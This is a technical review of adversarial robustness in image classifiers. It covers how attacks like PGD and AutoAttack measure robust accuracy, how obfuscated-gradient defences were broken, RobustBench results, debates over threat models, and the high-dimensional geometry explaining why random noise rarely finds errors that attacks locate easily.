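Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, and there are far too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust there or because the attack is too weak. The share of images still classified correctly is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

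Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change a label. These bounds are often far too low, but occasionally they come close to the upper bound set by attacks. For one MNIST network trained with certification in mind, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) cites a proven lower bound of 93.32% and gives an upper bound of 93.96% from its own attacks, so the true figure must lie between them.

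Without a useful lower bound, researchers can't tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack was weak, and this has repeatedly misled them. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, was once the leading defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated it within a year. Early adversarial training failed similarly, because it had made the network's gradients misleading without removing the nearby errors.

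Athalye and colleagues showed how common this was. They examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted in 2018, all claiming to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the network. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. This happened in three ways, and they found a way around each:

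- Some defences used an operation with no useful gradient. Rounding pixel values is one example, because a small change to the input usually leaves the output exactly the same. If a preprocessing step returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can run it normally but treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient.
- Some defences made random changes to the image or the network, so that a single gradient was unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
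- Some defences ran a long optimisation on the image first, which made the gradients vanish or explode. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the long calculation.

Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without the extra adversarial training that some of them included. The seventh kept 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47%. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that this study and two by Carlini and Wagner had shown to be weaker than reported.

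Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an evaluation has gone wrong:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack, which cannot see inside the network, does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some images.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient attack missed.

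The last sign gives random noise a modest role in worst-case testing. An attack that can follow gradients should do at least as well as 100,000 random guesses, so if it does worse, the attack is broken. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), who studied defences that inject random noise into the network in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they do not catch every case.

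### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Part of the trouble was that researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make it stall. Both new versions begin with steps of twice the budget and halve them when progress slows, restarting from the best point found so far.

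The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which has a weakness. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A defender could cause this just by multiplying all the class scores by a large number, which changes no labels. The second version therefore uses a ratio that such scaling cannot affect:

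−(correct class score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

On one CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy version left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while the ratio-based version, which targeted nine wrong classes in turn, left 41.16%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, as the 2013 search did. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that move the model's class scores closer to a misclassification. This selection makes it different from random noise, and because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed where they are useless. On one MNIST model with a reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 30.5% and Square Attack reduced it to zero.

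Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models from recent papers, not counting randomised ones. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

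RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It excludes models that have zero gradients, run an optimisation on each input or make random choices, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. The rule against random choices excludes defences that add noise when classifying an image. Croce and colleagues accept that noise can improve robustness, but they wanted scores they could trust.

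The leaderboard also flags a result as doubtful if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The model that prompted this rule had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it further to 7.4%.

Choosing a weaker attack can still affect comparisons. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for ImageNet classifiers under AutoAttack and under 100 rounds of PGD, both at a budget of 4/255. Eleven of them scored between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The test used only 1,000 images, so the change in order depended on a few of them.

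AutoAttack also has weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several newer results, including an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up an input before classification, loses its apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly. The pattern Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 has therefore continued, mostly among the kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes.

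### Scores and costs in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four of RobustBench's rankings. The best results were:

| Test | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
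| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel used a similar architecture for about half the models because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. If we count only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points, and the other averages change by half a point or less.

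The accuracy gap is different when the most robust models are compared with the most accurate ordinary models of any architecture. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%. On ImageNet, the gap is 12.2 points, and the best ordinary model scores 91.0%. These gaps also reflect differences in architecture and training, so they do not show the effect of adversarial training alone. They are still the relevant figures for someone choosing between the best available models.

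All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which takes a network that is already robust and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages. On the leading CIFAR-10 architecture, this raised accuracy under 50 rounds of PGD from 76.36% to 78.21% and barely changed clean accuracy. Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 31 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels can still make the leading model mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

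### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that these scores had little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. But an attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

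They also argued that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it is usually a large perturbation under any standard norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different from one another.

A third argument was that an attacker may not need a perturbation at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this attack easier.

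Two simple attacks succeeded against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept about 89% accuracy against PGD. Both left the digit readable but were not confined to the perturbation budget. Altering only the background pixels reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six attempts.

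Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion in the paper that a model with errors in a larger volume of input space should be easier to attack. He replied that volume is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image. That point has no volume, but on most undefended models it is very likely to be an error, which an error rate under noise would not reveal.

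He also suggested choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. In an example from his earlier work with Kannan and Kurakin, a defended model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases. By the same calculation, if we assume that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets everything wrong under attack, the leading robust model makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks exceed about 7% of inputs. For ImageNet the threshold is about 16%.

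The usual defence of small budgets is that they are a minimal test. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". An attacker who can change an image in any way that preserves its content can also make a change of 8/255, so a model's robust accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed its accuracy at the small budget. This argument holds for attackers who control every pixel value, such as someone uploading a file. It does not hold for someone putting stickers on a sign, who can make large changes but cannot set each pixel exactly.

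A low score is therefore good evidence that a model would fail against an attacker with full control of the image, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model is secure. The background attack on MNIST demonstrated this, and Croce and colleagues themselves warn that doing well on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in use. Goodfellow argued that the work should continue because small perturbations can reveal basic shortcomings of neural networks, whether or not any attacker would use them.

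## Why does random noise miss errors that lie so close?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly parallel to any given flat surface. Random noise therefore moves an image a long way along a flat decision boundary but only slightly towards it, while an attacker takes the shortest route to the boundary. A linear classifier with two classes is an exact example because its boundary is flat. Its label depends on the sign of a score, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

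### Changes that add up and changes that cancel

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. Raising pixel value i by ε changes the score by ε × wᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight and lowers every one with a negative weight. This perturbation is ε × sign(w), and all its changes push the score the same way:

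attacker's shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε. Some changes raise the score and others lower it, so most of them cancel. The shift averages zero, and its standard deviation gives its typical size:

typical random shift = ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Noise whose signs are set by coin tosses typically shifts the score by ε times the L2 norm of w. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, weights that are all 1 or −1, and ε = 8/255, the attacker shifts the score by 96 and the noise typically shifts it by 1.7. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √d, or about 55, even though the two perturbations have the same L2 norm and the same L∞ norm.

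The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. It is about 44 when the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, the ratio is 1, and changing that value in a randomly chosen direction matches the best attack half the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on the attacker's sum. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n pixel values, the score moves by εmn. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixel values there are, so individually negligible changes can add up to a large change in the score. They compared this to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever signal matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

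According to the formula εmn, attacks get stronger as images get larger if the weights stay the same size. But suppose we replace each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels and divide each weight by four, so that every image keeps its old score. The sum of the absolute weights has not changed, so an attacker with budget ε can change the score by as much as before. The L2 norm of the weights has halved, so independent noise has half its former effect, which widens the gap between the attack and the noise.

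Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such units are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Even networks of S-shaped units usually need careful tuning to keep the units in the middle of their range, where the curve is nearly straight.

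The fast gradient sign method tests this idea, because its single step is exactly the best L∞ attack on a linear classifier with two classes. A classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong at ε = 0.25. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (The images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε does not compare directly with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.)

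A single step would not work so reliably if the gradient changed direction completely within a short distance. These results support the linear explanation, but only roughly, because such large steps can reach an error without moving toward the nearest one.

### The distance to the boundary in a random direction

The same contrast appears when we measure perturbations by their L2 length. Let r be an image's boundary distance. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs along its normal, the direction at right angles to it. Moving the image a distance t at an angle θ to the normal brings it only t × cos θ closer, so reaching the boundary takes a distance of r / cos θ.

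To find a typical value of cos θ, we can choose coordinates so that the normal is one of the axes. The cosine is then a single coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and each coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d. When d is large, the coordinate closely follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, and its size is below 0.674/√d half the time. The median distance to the boundary is therefore:

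r × √d / 0.674 ≈ 1.48 × √d × r

This assumes we can move either way along the random line. If we can only move forwards, half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.5, an attacker needs to move only 0.5, but the median distance along a random line is about 41. The distance is so much longer because the median random line makes an angle of 89.3° with the normal. For comparison, an entirely black image is 55.4 from an entirely white one, so 41 is about three quarters of that distance.

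### Error rates under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise with the same σ on every pixel value has no preferred direction. However we turn the axes, each coordinate is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. Only the coordinate along the normal can carry the image across a flat boundary, and it has to exceed r. The error rate under noise is therefore:

error rate = Φ(−r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Ford and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, to calculate a distance from an error rate. For an image with r = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the formula gives:

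| Noise level σ | L2 length of the noise | Length as a multiple of r | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 11 | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 33 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 55 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 55.4 | 111 | 30.9% |

Noise with σ = 0.2 crosses a flat boundary at distance 0.5 in 0.6% of draws, whether the image has three pixel values or three million, because the formula does not include the number of pixel values, d. The length of the noise grows with √d, but all of the added length runs parallel to the boundary.

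If we hold the length of the noise fixed instead, it crosses a boundary at a given distance much less often as the number of dimensions grows, because the same length is spread over more pixel values and less of it falls in any one direction. Noise with a length of 5 crosses a boundary at distance 0.5 about 16% of the time in 100 dimensions, 0.08% in 1,000, and 0.0000015% in 3,072.

The formula applies to a single image and a single flat boundary, so it can be badly wrong when used with the average distance for a whole dataset. The smaller MNIST network in the 2013 experiments had an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or a length of about 1.6. For r = 1.6 and σ = 0.3, the formula gives about five errors in 100 million, but Szegedy and colleagues observed an error rate of 5%. Images lie at different distances from the boundary, and the closest ones cause most of the errors.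 If one image in ten had r = 0.1 and the rest were far away, noise with σ = 0.1 would produce an overall error rate of 1.6%. Each digit also has nine wrong classes, and its boundaries with them may not be flat.

### How rare are the errors?

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a bound for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. If the boundary is flat and δ is at least r, the probability of an error is at most:

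½ × (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2)

The errors fill the cap that the boundary cuts off the ball. By Pythagoras, the cap's flat side has radius √(δ² − r²), and the cap fits inside half of a ball with that radius. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so dividing the half-ball's volume by the original ball's gives the bound.

When the noise ball's radius δ is ten times the boundary distance r, the smaller ball's radius is only 0.5% less than the noise ball's. But in 3,072 dimensions, its volume is only about 0.995^3072, or 0.0000002, of the noise ball's. The noise causes an error with at most half that probability, or about one in ten million. The exact probability is about one in 70 million.

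Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random samples needed to find a nearby error grows exponentially with the dimension. This is correct if δ stays fixed. But the length of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ grows as σ√d, and substituting that for δ turns the bound into roughly ½ × exp(−r²/2σ²), which does not depend on the dimension. Whether random testing is impractical in high dimensions therefore depends on how the tester sets the size of the noise.

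### Other kinds of noise

Real noise is not always Gaussian or equally strong everywhere. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied a family of distributions ranging from sparse noise, which changes a few pixel values a lot, to noise that changes every value by an independent amount within a fixed range. For each distribution, they asked how far the noise must be scaled up to change the label with a chosen small probability, and compared that with the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured in the matching norm.

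For noise from an L2 ball, the ratio is √d times a constant that depends on the chosen probability. For independent changes within a fixed range, it is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights divided by their L2 norm, the same ratio as in the coin-toss example. This is of order √d if the weights point in a random direction. For the sparsest noise, the ratio is larger by a factor that grows with √(log d).

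The exceptions occur when the noise and the classifier are aligned with the same directions. For the classifier that uses a single pixel value, the ratio for independent changes within a fixed range does not grow with d. Correlated Gaussian noise can also remove the factor of √d. For example, if a classifier classifies images by their average brightness and the noise changes every pixel value by the same random amount, all of the noise points straight towards the boundary or straight away from it.

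Franceschi and colleagues extend these results to nearly flat boundaries, which stay between two parallel planes as far out from the image as the noise reaches. That distance is many times the distance to the boundary. Their theory, with a constant they had fitted to a linear MNIST classifier, gave good predictions of how well VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, tolerates several kinds of noise.

They also applied the theory to rounding pixel values, which acts much like adding independent noise within a fixed range. The theory correctly predicted that most ImageNet photographs could be rounded to about 3 bits per pixel value, or eight levels of brightness, without changing VGG-19's label. The test used dithering, which scatters the rounding errors so they look more random. Rounding to eight levels changes an image far more than the adversarial perturbations that fool such networks.

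Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, drops the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and its label is constant within each region. Kůrková proves that no region has more sides than the network has units. Noise can change the label only if it carries the image out of its region, across at least one of those sides. Adding up the chance of crossing each side gives, for a network with N units and noise of length δ:

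error rate ≤ N × exp(−a² × d / (2δ²))

The number of units only multiplies the bound, while the dimension appears in the exponent. In high dimensions, even a large network is therefore stable under noise of a fixed length if a is large enough.

But a is the distance to the nearest side of the region, and that side is often not part of the decision boundary. Most sides only mark where a unit inside the network switches on or off. With 10,000 units, d = 3,072 and δ = 5, the bound is below 1% if the nearest side is at least 0.48 away. If that distance is 0.1, the bound is about 5,400, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Large networks have so many sides that one is likely to be very close. Kůrková also states that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, which many image classifiers use.

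Kůrková concludes that the theorem supports only part of the 2013 comparison with rational numbers. The theorem supports the idea that nearby errors have very low probability, but not that they lie arbitrarily close to every image.

### Why is the boundary so close?

The dimension explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but not why an attack can be so small compared with the image. All of these calculations start from a given r. The factor of √d would be the same if the images were 20 from the boundary, and an attacker would then have to make a very visible change.

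Networks with random weights provide a partial answer. If the weights of a linear classifier point in a random direction, the image is itself a random direction from the classifier's point of view. The cosine between the two is about 1/√d, so if the boundary passes through the all-black image, the distance from the image to the boundary is about:

r ≈ ‖x‖ / √d

A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has a length of 27.7 as a vector, but lies only about 0.5 from the boundary. The vector is almost parallel to the boundary for the same reason that noise is.

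Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that this carries over to deep networks with random Gaussian weights. If we scale the image to have length √d, the proof has three main steps:

1. The network's output is no larger than some constant.
2. The gradient of the output is no smaller than some constant.
3. The gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the image.

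A step of constant length along the gradient is then enough to reverse the sign of the output, and that step is tiny compared with the image's length of √d. The third step of the argument is the hardest, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But only a few units have inputs close to zero, so a small step along the gradient switches few of them, and the network behaves almost like a random linear function.

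The constants get worse as the network gets deeper. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the dimension, a random network's output is nearly the same for all inputs, which rules out adversarial examples.

Their theorem allows wide networks, but not networks whose width grows exponentially with the dimension. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that limit and covered many activation functions besides ReLU. They did this by showing that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is the only direction the attacker needs, without having to show it for a whole neighbourhood of the image.

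*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) obtained a distance of about ‖x‖/√d for convolutional networks, again with a single gradient step. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is close to the shortest possible distance, because a random linear classifier rarely has a boundary much nearer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already proved that such perturbations exist, but did not give a way to find them.

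Both convolutional results apply poorly to ordinary photographs because they rely on the input having many channels (separate values at each position), and a colour photograph has only three. Daniely and Mehalel's result also excludes ReLU, though not smooth versions of it.

A network has random weights before training, when it cannot yet classify anything. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to hold. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem about trained two-layer networks, but it applies only when the number of training examples is at most about √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

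The MNIST results from 2013 suggest that training moves the boundary away from the digits. An MNIST digit has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.33, so random weights would put the boundary roughly that far away. The adversarial perturbations for the two trained networks had average lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8, around five times as far. An attacker could still reach the boundary without making the digits hard to read.

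Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear classifier cannot keep its score constant around each training image and also give different images different scores. A deep network can do both, because with enough units it can approximate almost any function. But Shalizi pointed out that ordinary training does not ensure that the network will learn such a function, so errors can remain close to the training images.

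Another argument does not depend on the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, in high dimensions, a small set of errors can be near most points. Suppose the images are spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. For at least half of the images, the nearest error is then within about 4% of the sphere's radius, whatever the shape of the error set. Real photographs have much more structure than this, and the book treats the result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. Montanari and Wu also object that the argument explains why errors are close but not why one step along the gradient finds them.

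Salvatore and colleagues compared ImageNet networks from RobustBench and found that those with higher robust accuracy assigned each class a region that had fewer dimensions and was further from random starting images. This fits their theory that each class extends in too many directions. However, it is a correlation across existing models, so it does not establish that shrinking the regions would move the boundary away from real photographs.

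### When noise does find the errors

Sutton and colleagues used a toy problem to show how a classifier can be accurate, easy to attack and stable under noise at once. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart. The classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would do little better than guessing.

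In 10,000 dimensions, the classifier mislabels fewer than two points in a million. The position of a random point along the line joining the centres varies by only about 0.01, so nearly every point is on the correct side, roughly 0.05 from the boundary. An attacker who can move a point by 0.1 can therefore push almost any point across. Random noise of length 1, ten times as long, moves a point only about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary and causes an error about 0.02% of the time.

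They then changed the problem so that noise would reveal the errors. The two classes are now halves of a single ball, with no gap between them at the boundary. The classifier labels every point correctly, but in high dimensions most of a half-ball's volume is close to its flat face. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical point is again about 0.01 from its position of balance, which is now the boundary itself. Noise of length 1 also moves points by about 0.01 perpendicular to the boundary, so it often moves them across it.

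Sutton and colleagues proved that the error rate in this second problem does not fall to zero as the dimension grows. For noise of length δ, a direct calculation gives a limit of arctan(δ)/π, which is 25% when δ = 1 and 3% when δ = 0.1. When they separated the half-balls by any fixed distance, the error rate again fell exponentially with the dimension.

In the problem without a gap, the attacker still has an advantage of a factor of about √d, because the typical attack is about 0.01 long and the noise is 1 long. But the distance to the boundary now shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which exactly offsets the weakening of the noise in the direction of the boundary. Noise misses the errors almost entirely only if typical points have a margin that is large compared with δ/√d.

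A linear classifier with random weights has no such margin either, since the distance from an image to its boundary is proportional to 1/√d when the image's length is fixed. Noise with σ = 0.1 would change this classifier's label for a typical MNIST digit about 9% of the time. The two networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained made no errors on their training digits under the same noise, which is further evidence that training had given those digits a margin, although a small one.

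## Does the rule hold for curved boundaries and partly random noise?

An attacker's √d advantage over random noise follows from assuming that the decision boundary is flat and that the noise leaves the attacker no choice of direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) relaxes both assumptions by considering curved boundaries and perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen.

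### Semi-random noise

Suppose someone generates m random patterns of static, each the size of the image, and lets an attacker add or subtract any amount of each. The attacker's perturbations then lie in a random m-dimensional subspace S of the input space. Semi-random noise is the shortest perturbation in S that changes the label:

r_S = the shortest r in S for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

With m = 1, the attacker can only move the image along one random line, which is the random case. With m = d, the patterns span the whole input space, so the length of r_S is the ordinary boundary distance r.

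When the boundary is flat, the attacker does best by moving along whatever part of the normal lies inside S. A random subspace contains about √(m/d) of the normal's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length:

‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) × r

For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.5, this gives:

| Dimensions open to the attacker (m) | Share of all 3,072 | Multiple of r | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
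| 1 | 0.03% | 55 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18 | 8.8 |
| 31 | 1% | 10 | 5.0 |
| 307 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 3,072 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

The exact length depends on which subspace is drawn, and Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds on how much it can vary. For a linear classifier with ten classes and m = 250, their theorem puts the length between 0.85 and 1.22 times √(d/m) × r, with a probability of about 98%. For m = 1, the multipliers at the same probability are 0.22 and about 1,650. Much of this wide range is unavoidable, because a single random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away.

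### How much can the boundary bend?

Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. R is the smallest such radius over the whole boundary, and the curvature is κ = 1/R. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, so its curvature is zero. If the boundary consists of spheres of equal radius, far enough apart, R is that radius.

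Their theorem for curved boundaries requires:

κ × r ≤ 0.2 × (m/d) / ζ

The number ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. If the condition holds for every class whose boundary is reasonably close, the length of r_S stays between 0.875 and 1.45 times what the rule predicts, apart from the variation that already exists with a flat boundary. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so the theorem allows the sharp corners that usually occur where the boundaries of three classes meet, even in a linear classifier.

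The condition keeps the boundary nearly flat over the length of the attacker's path. To get a distance r closer to the boundary, the path must move sideways by about √(d/m) × r. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R departs from a flat surface by about s²/(2R), which is (d/m) × r²/(2R) for this path. If that departure is small compared with r, the path meets the boundary roughly where it would have met a flat one. At the limit of the condition, with ζ = 1, the departure is a tenth of r.

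A strongly curved boundary can break the rule in either direction. If the boundary is a sphere of radius r centred on the image, every direction reaches it after a distance r, so random noise is as dangerous as an attack. If the boundary bends away from the image, noise may never reach it. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 10 whose nearest point is 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who can perturb the image in any direction needs to move it only 0.5. Under the rule, an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation of length 5. But nearly all such subspaces miss the ball, so no perturbation within them would work, whatever its length.

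The condition is very demanding. For r = 0.5 and m = 0.01d, R has to be at least 250, while the distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image is only 55. For m = 1, R has to be at least 7,680, even before allowing for ζ, which is very large when m = 1. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but the boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. No ball fits into a crease, so κ is infinite. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover many of the networks people use, and experiments are needed to find out whether the rule works for them.

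### Tests on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, an early convolutional design, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace, searched it for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, and divided the length by the boundary distance. They then multiplied the average ratio by √(m/d), so that the result should be 1 if the rule holds. The table gives the averages and standard deviations:

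| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

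The rule was never off by more than 10% on average. The spread is widest on MNIST because 1/100 of 784 dimensions is only about eight. The small excess over 1 on the other datasets is probably real, since a perfectly flat boundary would give about 1.02 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on ImageNet in the last column. A boundary that bends slightly away from the image could cause the excess, as could a search that misses the shortest perturbation.

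The table omits m = 1, the purely random case, where the theorem is weakest. An average would not have been informative there, because with a flat boundary, a few lines run nearly parallel to it and go so far before crossing it that the expected ratio is infinite. A median would have been better. For this case, Fawzi and colleagues show only one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels "artichoke" after each kind of perturbation. The random noise is plainly visible, and the semi-random noise with m = 10 is much fainter.

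They also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing the adversarial direction and a random one. The boundaries in these slices were nearly straight except where different classes met. The curvature estimated from the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition at m = 0.001d, but they acknowledged that this was not the curvature in their theorem. A slice along a random direction can easily miss a bend that exists in only a few directions.

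*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found such bends in LeNet and another convolutional network. It measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image, so directions computed from 100 training images also had high curvature near new images. The networks were most sensitive in these directions. About 0.6 of the length of an adversarial perturbation lay in the subspace of the 200 most curved shared directions, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

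The √(d/m) rule can work even where the theorem's condition fails. The condition depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, but a random direction contains a little of every direction, so the boundary's curvature along it is, on average, the mean of all the curvatures. A few sharp bends among thousands of nearly flat directions hardly change that mean.

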